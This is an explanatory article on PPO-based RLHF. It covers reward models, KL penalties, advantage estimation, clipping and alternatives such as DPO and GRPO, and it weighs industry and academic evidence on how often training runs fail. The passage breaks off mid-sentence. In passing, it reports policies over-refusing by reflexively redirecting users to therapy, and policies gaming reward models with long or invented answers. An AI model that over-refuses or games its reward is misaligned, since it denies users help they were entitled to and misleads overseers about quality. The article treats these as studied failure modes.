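# Why industry and academic reports disagree on how unstable PPO-based RLHF is

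## How PPO-based RLHF works and where a run can go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Developers use it late in training, after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Pretraining gives a model knowledge and fluency but does not train it to answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model names George W. Bush, then continues with a governor, a senator and fragments of unrelated web pages. The model that has also gone through RLHF and related training answers in two sentences and stops.

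Researchers first tried human feedback on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on text summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method at OpenAI to a broad range of written instructions and called the resulting models InstructGPT. It used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm developed at OpenAI for robot control and video games and described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO became the standard optimiser for RLHF. Industry papers mostly present it as working, while many academic papers call it unstable and propose replacements.

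### The three stages

InstructGPT's training had three stages, and most later RLHF follows the same outline.

Training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the pretrained model, GPT-3, learned to predict the roughly 13,000 answers in the training set token by token. The resulting SFT model answers questions, but it can only imitate the examples.

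Next, for each of about 33,000 training prompts, the SFT model produced several answers, and contractors ranked them from best to worst. A second network, the reward model, learned from these rankings to give any answer a single number, its reward. Ranking answers is easier than writing them, and the trained reward model can score any number of new answers without more human rankings.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. A copy of the SFT model, called the policy, wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and PPO adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nearly all of what people call RLHF instability occurs in this stage, although some of the causes lie in the reward model.

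### From human comparisons to a reward

The reward model needs a rule that connects scores to human choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then makes the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

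L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. A reward of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and reward curves from two different reward models are not comparable.

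A reward model can be fairly accurate on held-out comparisons and still be a poor training signal for PPO. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, examined the test cases where their reward models disagreed most with people. In these cases, the Chinese model scored longer answers higher, even though some contained invented facts, and the English model gave lower scores to answers that admitted a lack of information. They also found that a reward model reached about its final accuracy after 200 training steps, a fifth of the way through, but PPO gave unsatisfactory results with that early version.

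A policy that pursues such a score without restraint will find its weak spots. The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the SFT model. The quantity that PPO maximises is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability for the same answer. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Suppose the policy has become 100 times as likely as the reference model to write a certain answer. The logarithm is 4.6, and with β = 0.1 the penalty takes 0.46 off the reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near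 the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from shrinking to a single high-scoring answer. Setting β is a compromise. With a very small β the policy is free to exploit the reward model, and with a very large one it hardly moves.

### One PPO step

PPO treats writing an answer as a series of decisions. At each decision, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token.

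**Sampling.** The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, typically several hundred. The software stores the probability that the policy gave to each token it generated. PPO later uses these as the "old" probabilities.

In the scoring step, the reward model assigns each finished answer one score, and the reference model computes a probability for every token. Each token then receives a small reward or deduction, equal to −β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. The last token also receives the reward model's score, so a 300-token answer gets only one score for its quality.

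**Estimating advantages.** PPO has to spread that one judgement over all the tokens. For this it uses a further network, the value function or critic, which predicts from a partly written answer how much reward is still to come. If the prediction rises after a token, the token was probably a good choice. The measure of this is the one-step error

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

in which r_t is the reward for token t, V is the critic's prediction and γ is a discount on later rewards, which RLHF normally sets to 1 (no discount). Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combined these errors into a weighted sum:

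A_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

This is generalized advantage estimation. The advantage A_t is how much better the token turned out than the critic predicted. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the estimate gives to later tokens.

For example, suppose a three-token answer gets a final score of 1.0, ignoring the KL penalty. The critic predicts 0.4 before the first token, 0.5 after it and 0.8 after the second, so the three errors are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. With λ = 0, the first token's advantage is its own error, 0.1. With λ = 1, it is the sum of all three errors, 0.6, which equals the final score minus the critic's first prediction. With λ = 0.95, a common setting, it is 0.57.

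If the critic wrongly predicts 0.2 instead of 0.5 after the first token, the advantage with λ = 0 becomes −0.2, and PPO makes the token less likely even though it led to a good answer. With λ = 1 the advantage is still 0.6, because the critic's later predictions cancel out. But a high λ also makes the advantage noisier, because the first token gets credit or blame for everything that came after it, including luck. Schulman, Moritz and their colleagues considered bias from the critic's errors more dangerous than noise. More samples average out noise but don't correct a critic that is systematically wrong.

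**Computing the ratio and clipping it.** PPO reuses each batch for several small updates, since generating answers is expensive. After the first update the policy is no longer quite the model that wrote the answers. PPO keeps track of this with a ratio for each token:

ρ_t = (new probability of the token) / (old probability of the token)

The ratio starts at 1 and moves away as the policy changes. The objective to be maximised is

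min( ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t )

with ε often 0.2, so that the clip function holds the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2.

Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the policy wrote it, and updates have since raised this to 0.13. The ratio is 1.3, which clipping reduces to 1.2. If the advantage is +2, the unclipped term is 2.6 and the clipped term is 2.4. PPO uses the smaller, 2.4. Raising the probability further doesn't change this value, so the token no longer contributes to the update. If the advantage is −2, the terms are −2.6 and −2.4, and the smaller is the unclipped −2.6. PPO then lowers the probability as it would without clipping. Clipping therefore stops PPO from moving a probability further in the right direction once it has moved far enough, but still lets PPO correct a move in the wrong direction.

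Clipping is only a soft limit on each step. It removes the incentive to move the probability further past 0.12 but doesn't bring it back, and updates for other tokens can still push it further because all tokens share the same network weights.

Clipping mattered a good deal in the original experiments. Schulman and colleagues tested variants of PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds each, and scaled the scores so that 0 was a random policy and 1 was the best result on the task. The average score was 0.82 with ε = 0.2. Without any clipping or penalty it was −0.39, mainly because the policy did extremely badly on one task. The choice of ε had a smaller effect, with averages of 0.76 at ε = 0.1 and 0.70 at ε = 0.3.

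**Updating the policy and the critic.** The optimiser changes the policy's weights to increase the clipped objective. It also trains the critic to reduce the squared difference between the critic's predictions and a target, which is a better estimate of the reward to come. The target is the advantage plus the critic's earlier prediction. In the example above, with λ = 0.95, the critic predicted 0.4 at the start and its target is 0.97. The software commonly makes one to four such updates per batch, then discards the batch, and the updated policy generates new answers.

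PPO-based RLHF restrains the policy in two ways that are easy to confuse. Clipping limits how fast the policy changes by comparing it with its version from the start of the batch, but small changes can still add up and take the policy very far from where it began. The KL penalty limits this total distance over the whole run by comparing the policy with the reference model.

### Four models and the curves to watch

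PPO-based RLHF uses four networks at once: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference model. Only the policy and the critic learn during this stage. In *Lecture 4* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert puts each network at about 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters at 16-bit precision. The weights alone therefore take about 56 gigabytes, and training needs additional memory. Some implementations save memory by letting the critic share most of its network with the policy.

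Engineers cannot read every answer, so they follow a run through a handful of curves. The table lists the ranges from Lambert's lecture and the failure each curve can reveal.

| Curve | Healthy run | Warning sign | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Steady rise | Spikes, oscillation or a plateau | Unstable updates, or learning that has stalled |
| KL from the reference model | Slow rise from 0 to about 2–5 | Above 10, or flat at 0 | The policy is running away, or is not learning |
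| Answer length | Stable or slightly rising | Continuous climb | The policy is exploiting a reward model that favours long answers |
| Critic loss | Falls | Does not fall | The critic is not learning, so the advantages are unreliable |
| Policy loss | Falls | Grows without limit or becomes undefined | Divergence, a numerical breakdown |
| Share of tokens that PPO clips | 5–30% | 0% or above 50% | Clipping never acts, or the policy is changing too fast |
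| Entropy (how widely the policy spreads its choices) | Slow fall | Crash to 0 | The policy repeats a few patterns |

Lambert offers these numbers as illustrations, and they do not carry over to every set-up. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) found that PPO clipped less than 5% of the time in its RLHF runs, just outside the healthy range above, and that removing clipping did no harm. Answers can also become too short. In one of the paper's comparisons on dialogue data, the PPO-trained model's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, while those from the other methods averaged between 39 and 104.

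The reward curve is the least trustworthy measure of a PPO run, because reward is what PPO works to increase. Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a plain version of PPO and saw the reward rise and the training loss stabilise, but human judges and GPT-4 did not find the answers correspondingly better. This is over-optimisation: the policy had learned to produce patterns that the reward model overrated. The problem was visible in the KL divergence, the length of the answers and their perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model. The damaged policy wrote uniformly longer answers and assigned them very high probability.

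### DPO, RLOO and GRPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, drops the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It starts from a mathematical fact about the KL-penalised objective: the best possible policy for a given reward is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled. Turned around, this expresses the reward as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt that term cancels, so the Bradley–Terry loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

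L_DPO = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs the policy still ranks in the wrong order. It needs two networks, the policy and the reference model, and a fixed set of comparisons. The policy generates no answers during training, so there is no critic, advantage estimate or clipping.

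REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) still uses reinforcement learning but has no critic. The policy generates several answers to each prompt, and the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the others. With rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the best answer has a baseline of 2 and an advantage of +4, and the worst has a baseline of 3.67 and an advantage of −2.67. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage because RLOO treats the whole answer as a single action. Ahmadian and colleagues proposed it for RLHF because the reward model scores only complete answers anyway. Its drawback is that it requires more sampling per prompt.

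Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematical reasoning, also compares answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the whole group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For the same four rewards, the best answer gets +1.60 and the worst −1.07. GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clipping, but normally adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term instead of deducting it from the reward. Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which all answers score nearly alike.

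### Dependable and unstable

Reports that PPO is stable and reports that PPO-based RLHF is unstable may both be correct. Schulman and colleagues credited PPO with the "stability and reliability" of older, more complicated methods, though their robot experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, which are tiny compared with any language model. Ouyang and colleagues then used it on models of up to 175 billion parameters. Their human judges preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, and preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A year later, Rafailov and colleagues described RLHF as "a complex and often unstable procedure", and Zheng and colleagues wrote of repeated failures and a huge cost in trial and error. A win rate measures a finished model that somebody decided to keep, and doesn't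 show how many runs came before it. "Often unstable" doesn't give a number of failed runs either. A team about to start training would want to know how many runs out of ten, at its own model size and with its own software, will end in a model it can use.

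## What the industry papers claimed and what their appendices report

The industry case for PPO-based RLHF rests largely on three projects: OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant (2022) and Meta's Llama 2-Chat (2023). Each produced a model that people rated well. None of the three teams published how many runs it started and how many it discarded, but OpenAI and Anthropic reported some details about unstable runs in appendices, a figure caption and passing remarks.

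### The headline results

InstructGPT's best-known result is that judges preferred its outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues also gave GPT-3 a prompt with worked examples, which makes it behave more like an assistant, and judges still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a text in the prompt, the InstructGPT models made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

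PPO also lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. The team reduced these drops by adding ordinary next-token training on pretraining text to the PPO updates. The name InstructGPT refers to the models trained with this mixture, which matters for the failures described below.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's work on seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers preferred the final assistant's answers to those of professional writers, hired to write high-quality answers, about 57% of the time. The paper warns that this may not reflect performance on real tasks. When the prompt contained no examples, RLHF raised the average score on standard language tests for the 13 billion and 52 billion parameter models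 and lowered it for the smaller ones.

Meta compared its 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts. Human raters preferred Llama 2-Chat in 36% of the comparisons and ChatGPT in 32.5%, and called the other 31.5% ties. At first, many members of the team preferred training on written examples, which give a model more information than a comparison does, and knew reinforcement learning mainly for its instability. They ended up judging reinforcement learning highly effective, especially given its cost and the time it took. That judgment covers the whole procedure, including the human comparisons and the reward models, so it doesn't settle whether PPO is as unstable as its reputation suggests.

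### Runs that diverged or became unstable

The clearest record of failed runs is in InstructGPT's appendix on learning rates, which set how far each update moves the model's weights. Ouyang and colleagues tested rates spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.55 × 10⁻⁵, on models with 1.3 billion and 6 billion parameters. Without pretraining text mixed in, every run with a rate above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged.

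That threshold is the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, about 3.2 times the lowest rate. The paper doesn't list every rate, but the ones it names fit a grid of seven values, each about 1.47 times the one before. If that was the grid, three of the seven rates failed at each model size.

The scan is better evidence of how little room for error there was than of a failure rate of three in seven, because engineers run such scans to find out where training breaks and so include rates that may well be too high. A team that chose a rate five times the lowest one would have ended up with no model at either size.

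Mixing in pretraining text made the results less sensitive to the learning rate, and the InstructGPT models were trained this way. The team used eight pretraining examples for every answer the policy generated, which doubled the training time. Anyone who copies the method without the pretraining text is using the version that diverged.

At 175 billion parameters, the team had the resources to try only two learning rates, 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.74 × 10⁻⁶. Both lie in the lower part of the range, where the smaller models had not diverged. The appendix mentions no divergence at this size, but we can't tell from two cautious settings at what learning rate the largest model would have diverged.

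Ouyang and colleagues also ran one small test of repeatability, training the 1.3-billion-parameter model with their default settings and three random seeds, for twice the usual number of answers. They report no divergence, though scores on two reading tests started above GPT-3's and fell slightly below them. Three runs are weak evidence, because even if 30% of runs failed, three in a row would succeed about a third of the time. These runs also used the pretraining mix and settings that the team had already tuned.

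Anthropic's main admission of instability is in a figure caption. Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They trained policies against the reward models from one half and used those from the other to check whether the gains were real. There were two sets of seven policies, each with one policy per model size. In one set, every policy learned from a 52-billion-parameter reward model, while in the other, each policy learned from a reward model of its own size. According to the caption, the team stopped some runs early because they had become unstable, and smaller models were generally harder to stabilise. The caption doesn't give the number of runs stopped or their model sizes.

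The paper suggests that the likely cause was the reward models' training data, which consisted of answers from 52-billion-parameter models. Answers from a much smaller model look different from that data, so the reward models scored them unreliably. The paper describes it as interesting that models more than fifty times smaller could improve at all under these conditions.

This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate it from other effects of model size. Even the small reward models had learned from comparisons of the large models' answers. A direct test would have been to collect comparisons of the small models' own answers and check whether the instability went away.

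Bai and colleagues mention another failure only to explain missing data. They applied their usual RLHF procedure to models that had received extra training on Python code, but had difficulty training the 3-billion-parameter model stably and excluded it from the results. They kept smaller code models, which suggests that size alone was not the problem. The resulting chart shows a regular trend, with small models getting worse at programming after RLHF and large ones getting better. A reader who looks only at the chart could easily miss that one size never produced a usable run.

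Some runs trained smoothly and still produced poor assistants. Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's policies gave the same exaggerated answer to any remotely sensitive question, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed the slightest displeasure. Anthropic attributes this to over-optimisation for harmlessness, since refusing is easier to learn than being helpful and scores well on harmful requests. It partly solved the problem by using a larger share of prompts that called for help. PPO had optimised the reward as intended in these runs, and the problem came from the reward and the choice of prompts. A count of diverged runs would therefore miss them, even though their answers made the models much less useful.

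Over-optimisation also appeared in the split-data experiment. The reward models used in training and the independent ones gave similar scores until a policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the ones used in training gave higher scores.

### How the teams kept PPO under control

OpenAI avoided one source of instability by using a single 6-billion-parameter reward model, and a critic of the same size, for policies of every size. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower error, but their training was less stable, which made them worse starting points for the critic. They would also have required much more compute. In preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models trained stably across a wide range of learning rates and led to equally good policies. The critic for the largest InstructGPT model was therefore about 29 times smaller than the model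 itself.

The teams disagreed about the KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues set its weight β to 0.02, after finding that human ratings were best at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. Bai and colleagues used 0.001 and suspected that the penalty might be completely unnecessary. Their KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty typically took less than 0.1 off the reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 0.1 raises the predicted preference from 50% to only 52.5%.

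Two developers therefore obtained good models with penalty weights that differed by a factor of 20. A value that works well in one set-up is thus not required in another, though the weight may still matter, since the developers' other choices differed too. Anthropic's team also regarded any KL divergence below 100 as typical, whereas several tens would be a clear warning sign by the illustrative limits in the previous section's table.

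With such a weak penalty, Anthropic depended on other precautions. The team scanned a variety of settings and chose a learning rate equal to 1% of the pretraining rate. Reusing each batch more often typically made results more stable, so the team trained the final models on each batch four times. It also halved their learning rate after every 100,000 samples. A group that copied only the KL weight from the paper would miss the other settings that the team had tuned with it.

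Meta trained five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat with human feedback and used only rejection sampling until the fourth. In rejection sampling, the model generates several answers to each prompt, the reward model selects the best one, and the model then learns to imitate it through supervised training. This method doesn't use PPO's critic, probability ratio or clipping. Meta later combined the two methods, first fine-tuning on the selected answers and then applying PPO to the resulting model.

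Because of this order, PPO began with models that already did well on the reward it was supposed to increase, which affects what Llama 2 can show about PPO. By the third version, before Meta used PPO, Llama 2-Chat already scored higher than ChatGPT for both helpfulness and safety on Meta's own reward models. Meta used only the 70-billion-parameter model to generate answers for rejection sampling, and trained the smaller models on the selected answers.

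The PPO stage was also short. Meta ran it for 200 to 400 iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. An iteration on the largest model took about 330 seconds, so a full run took 18 to 37 hours. Meta set β to 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones, and standardised the reward scores to make training more stable.

Rejection sampling also caused problems in Llama 2-Chat, whose third version became worse at writing rhymes because it was trained only on answers from the version before it. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions fixed this. Some RLHF problems therefore come from repeatedly training a model on its own output, whichever optimiser a team uses.

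### A good final model and a low failure rate

The three projects show that a skilled team with enough computing power can use PPO to train a model that people prefer. This rules out the strongest version of the academic complaint, that PPO doesn't work on large language models. But it doesn't show how many runs failed along the way.

All three teams also chose among candidate models. Ouyang and colleagues had human judges rate the models from their learning-rate experiments and kept the checkpoints (saved copies of a model) with the highest ratings. Meta compared several variants at each stage, first with its reward models and then, for major versions, with human raters. The best of several runs will usually look better than a typical one, even if the runs differ only by chance.

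Anthropic's weekly schedule is the best indirect evidence that its training runs were reliable. About once a week, the team added new human comparisons to its data, trained new reward models, and trained new policies against them instead of continuing with the old ones. That schedule would have been hard to keep if most large runs had failed. The team also completed two 52-billion-parameter runs with identical settings to compare two sets of training data, and crowdworkers rated several snapshots from each run.

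Still, a laboratory can meet a weekly deadline by starting several runs at once or restarting from a checkpoint when one goes wrong. Bai and colleagues don't say how often they had to do either. Their schedule makes a very high failure rate at 52 billion parameters unlikely, but the rate could still have been high enough to be a serious problem for a university group with only enough money for three runs.

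The reported failure rate also depends heavily on whether a team counts the runs it used to find good settings. Suppose a team tries 12 combinations of settings, once each, and half of them fail. It then repeats the best combination ten times and sees one failure. It can truthfully report a failure rate of 1 in 10 or 7 in 22. The evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic fits this pattern, with trouble during the search for good settings and with unusual starting models, and fairly dependable training afterwards. A newcomer has to do the search first, and may run out of money before finding settings that train dependably.

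### What developers disclose in 2025 and 2026

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) still calls PPO "industry-standard" and attributes its wide use to stability and robustness in large-scale training. But this is a remark in a research paper on reward models, not a developer's account of how it trained a released model. Lambert lists PPO, GRPO and the older REINFORCE as the algorithms that popularised RLHF, and describes GRPO as particularly popular for reasoning tasks.

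DeepSeek is the clearest case of a developer that uses another method and gives reasons. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes the company's January 2025 report on its reasoning model R1. For an early version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek used GRPO and replaced the learned reward model with fixed rules that checked whether an answer was correct and in the right format. It dropped the learned reward model because it had found that over-optimisation, or "reward hacking", could occur in large-scale training.

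DeepSeek also abandoned reward models that score each step of an answer, because it was hard to define a step in general reasoning or judge whether one was correct. The company also considered over-optimisation inevitable with such models. These objections concern learned rewards, so they would apply equally to PPO, GRPO or any other method that trains a policy against such rewards.

For its next generation of models, DeepSeek first trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics and coding, using GRPO with settings close to those of its earlier models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It then combined more than ten of them through on-policy distillation, which replaced a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists assign to each possible next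 token. DeepSeek's reason for the change was that combining skills through mixed reinforcement learning, or by merging model weights, often makes performance worse.

Training can be unstable without PPO too. On-policy distillation has no critic or learned reward, but *DeepSeek-V4* reports that one form of it produces noisy updates and often leads to unstable training. That form uses fewer resources because it looks only at the token the student model generated, taking the difference between the teacher's and student's log probabilities for that token as the advantage. DeepSeek therefore compared the two models' probabilities across the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, which required extra engineering to keep memory use manageable.

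For tasks without a checkable answer, DeepSeek dropped the usual reward model. The policy itself now judges answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning trains it both to write answers and to judge them. DeepSeek says the older approach needs a lot of human annotation, while the new one needs little and gives robust scores. It does not cite repeated failures of PPO runs as a reason for these changes.

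Other developers have kept the learned reward model and restricted its use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, uses GRPO with a learned reward model of 8 billion parameters. A learned reward is especially easy to exploit, so the RLHF stage is short and comes last to give the policy less time to do so. The developers used prompts from Anthropic's 2022 data. When they tried a more varied set, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse, apparently because the reward model couldn't score those prompts reliably. They too had to decide where to stop, and they released the checkpoint from iteration 29.

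*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), from the chip company Nvidia, instead makes RLHF the first of several stages of reinforcement learning. It reports that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. The team therefore used only prompts from that data. It also left out mathematics prompts, after finding that including them lowered the score on a competition mathematics test by 2%. Larger reward models, such as those with 72 billion parameters, handled unfamiliar answers better.

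This supports Anthropic's explanation from 2022. In both cases, training became unstable when the reward model had to score text unlike its training data, although the unfamiliar text was answers from small models in Anthropic's case and prompts in Nvidia's. It also gives another reason why two teams using the same optimiser might have very different experiences. A group that downloads a public reward model and applies it to a different policy has it score unfamiliar text, which a developer avoids by collecting fresh comparisons of its own model's answers every week.

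Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) names different obstacles: the cost of reinforcement learning and the model's design. ERNIE 5.0 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its network for each token. This design worsens the training–inference mismatch and makes training less stable.

These reports are too few to show how many developers still use PPO with a learned reward model. *DeepSeek-V4* and *Rufus-Air* name GRPO, but they don't show what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta use for their current models. A developer's switch to GRPO is also weak evidence that PPO was unstable, since DeepSeek's stated reasons concern the reward, the cost of human annotation and merging skills.

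Developers can be open about instability when they choose to be. DeepSeek describes how sudden jumps in the loss interrupted pretraining, how returning to an earlier checkpoint helped only for a while, and which two changes kept training stable. For the specialist models, it names GRPO and mentions that the settings stayed close to earlier ones, which suggests that they carried over reasonably well. But it doesn't describe any problems in that training or report how many runs it needed.

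## What the papers proposing alternatives claimed and tested

In April and May 2023, four papers proposed replacements for PPO and gave its difficulty as a reason. DPO became the best known of these methods. Their experiments show that a simpler method could match or beat the PPO models tested. They are much weaker evidence that PPO was unstable, because none of the papers gives a failure rate for PPO.

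### Why PPO's updates might be noisy

Rafailov and colleagues call RLHF "often unstable" in their abstract and offer a theoretical explanation in Section 5.2. They start from the KL-penalised reward that PPO maximises and subtract one more term:

r(x, y) − β log Σ_y′ π_ref(y′|x) e^(r(x, y′)/β) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The sum runs over every possible answer y′ to the prompt. The middle term, a normalising term, is higher for prompts on which the reference model tends to score better. It is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so subtracting it doesn't change which policy is best, but leaving it out can make the updates much noisier.

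PPO is a policy-gradient method. These methods sample an answer and raise its probability in proportion to its reward. Suppose a policy chooses between two answers with equal probability, and the better one earns a reward of 11 and the worse one 9. The policy's only parameter is the log-odds of choosing the better answer. Without the normalising term, sampling the better answer changes this parameter by +5.5 (before the learning rate scales it down), and sampling the worse one changes it by −4.5. The average change is +0.5, which is in the right direction, but half of the updates lower the odds of the better answer, and each update is about ten times as large as the average.

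With β = 1, the normalising term is 10.4, and subtracting it leaves rewards of about 0.6 and −1.4. The updates are then +0.28 and +0.72. They still average +0.5, and both are in the right direction.

Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible answers to a real prompt, so a policy-gradient method has to estimate the normalization term. PPO's critic can do this, but Rafailov and colleagues point out that a critic can be hard to train. Some earlier projects subtracted the reward of a human-written answer, which in effect estimates the term from a single sample. DPO needs no estimate because the term cancels out of its loss.

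Rafailov and colleagues argue cautiously that the variance "could" be high and that a value function "can" be difficult to optimise. PPO normally has a critic, so the argument applies to a PPO run only if the critic's estimates are poor. Rafailov and colleagues don't report how large the critic's errors were or how noisy the updates became. The argument also doesn't count against reinforcement learning in general, since some methods, such as RLOO, have no critic to train.

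### The DPO experiments

In the most controlled of the paper's three experiments, a GPT-2 model received the first few words of a film review and had to continue it in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so Rafailov and colleagues could measure exactly how much reward each method gained and how far it moved the policy from the reference model.

"Direct Preference Optimization" tested three versions of PPO in its sentiment experiment. One learned from a reward model, and the other two received the true scores from the classifier that defined the reward. One of those two used an off-the-shelf implementation, and the other normalised the rewards and had better-tuned settings. The version with the learned reward model also had these improvements, so the PPO baseline was not neglected.

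The experiment had 22 runs across all methods. Each PPO run used one of four KL divergence targets, and DPO and a method called unlikelihood training each had four settings of their own. The paper doesn't break down the total, but 12 PPO runs, four DPO runs, four unlikelihood training runs and two runs of supervised fine-tuning on preferred answers would add up to 22. In that case, each PPO version ran once at each setting, so there is no way to tell how much its results vary with the random seed.

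In the DPO paper's experiment, DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO was trained on the true reward. Errors in the reward model therefore can't explain the whole difference. But the result concerns how efficiently PPO gained reward, and the paper doesn't report that any run diverged or collapsed.

In the second experiment, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared the summaries with ones written by people. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, which was PPO's best setting. (A higher temperature makes a model choose less likely tokens more often.) Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time.

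The gap between DPO and PPO was small enough that the wording of GPT-4's instructions changed which one it preferred. DPO won 54% of direct comparisons when the instructions called for a concise summary, but 47% when they were simpler. Rafailov and colleagues used the first version for their main results because it agreed better with human judges. DPO had a clearer lead on news articles, which neither model had been fine-tuned on. Its summaries beat the reference summaries in 36% of comparisons, while PPO's did so in 26%.

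The paper also describes DPO as more robust than PPO to changes in sampling temperature. At high temperatures, PPO's summaries could become as poor as those of the original GPT-J model. This sensitivity is a disadvantage for users, but it is a property of the finished model, which may still have come from a smooth training run.

PPO did worst in the third experiment, on dialogue. There, Rafailov and colleagues used a public PPO checkpoint that another group had trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, instead of training their own. Judging by its name, the checkpoint had 6 billion parameters. They tried different prompts and temperatures but couldn't get it to outperform an untuned 2.8-billion-parameter model.

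This is the closest the paper comes to showing an unusable PPO model. But it is only one checkpoint, and we can't tell from the paper whether its training was unstable, its settings were poor or it needed a different prompt format. For the rest of the experiment, Rafailov and colleagues replaced PPO with a stand-in, generating 128 answers from a fine-tuned model and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this stand-in or better.

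The DPO paper's appendices don't give a count of failed PPO runs either. They do show that training can collapse without reinforcement learning. Unlikelihood training raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones, without DPO's weighting of the examples. On the Reddit posts, the resulting model repeated the word "when" dozens of times.

A method can score lower than another without being unstable, or the reverse. If ten PPO runs all won 57% of comparisons, PPO would be worse than DPO in this test but dependable. If six runs won 65% and four collapsed, PPO's best model would beat DPO's, but PPO would be a risky choice for a group that could do only one run. The DPO experiments show that PPO scored lower, and even that result depends on tuning, since a carefully tuned PPO beat DPO in a later study.

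### RRHF, RAFT and SLiC-HF

The other three papers made similar complaints about PPO but proposed different methods. In *RRHF*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected several answers to each prompt, scored them with a reward model and trained the policy to give higher probabilities to the higher-scoring answers. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) had the policy generate up to 32 answers to each prompt, fine-tuned it on the best one and repeated the process. This resembles the rejection sampling Meta used for Llama 2-Chat.

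Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, worked with pairs of summaries, a better one y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, and minimised the loss

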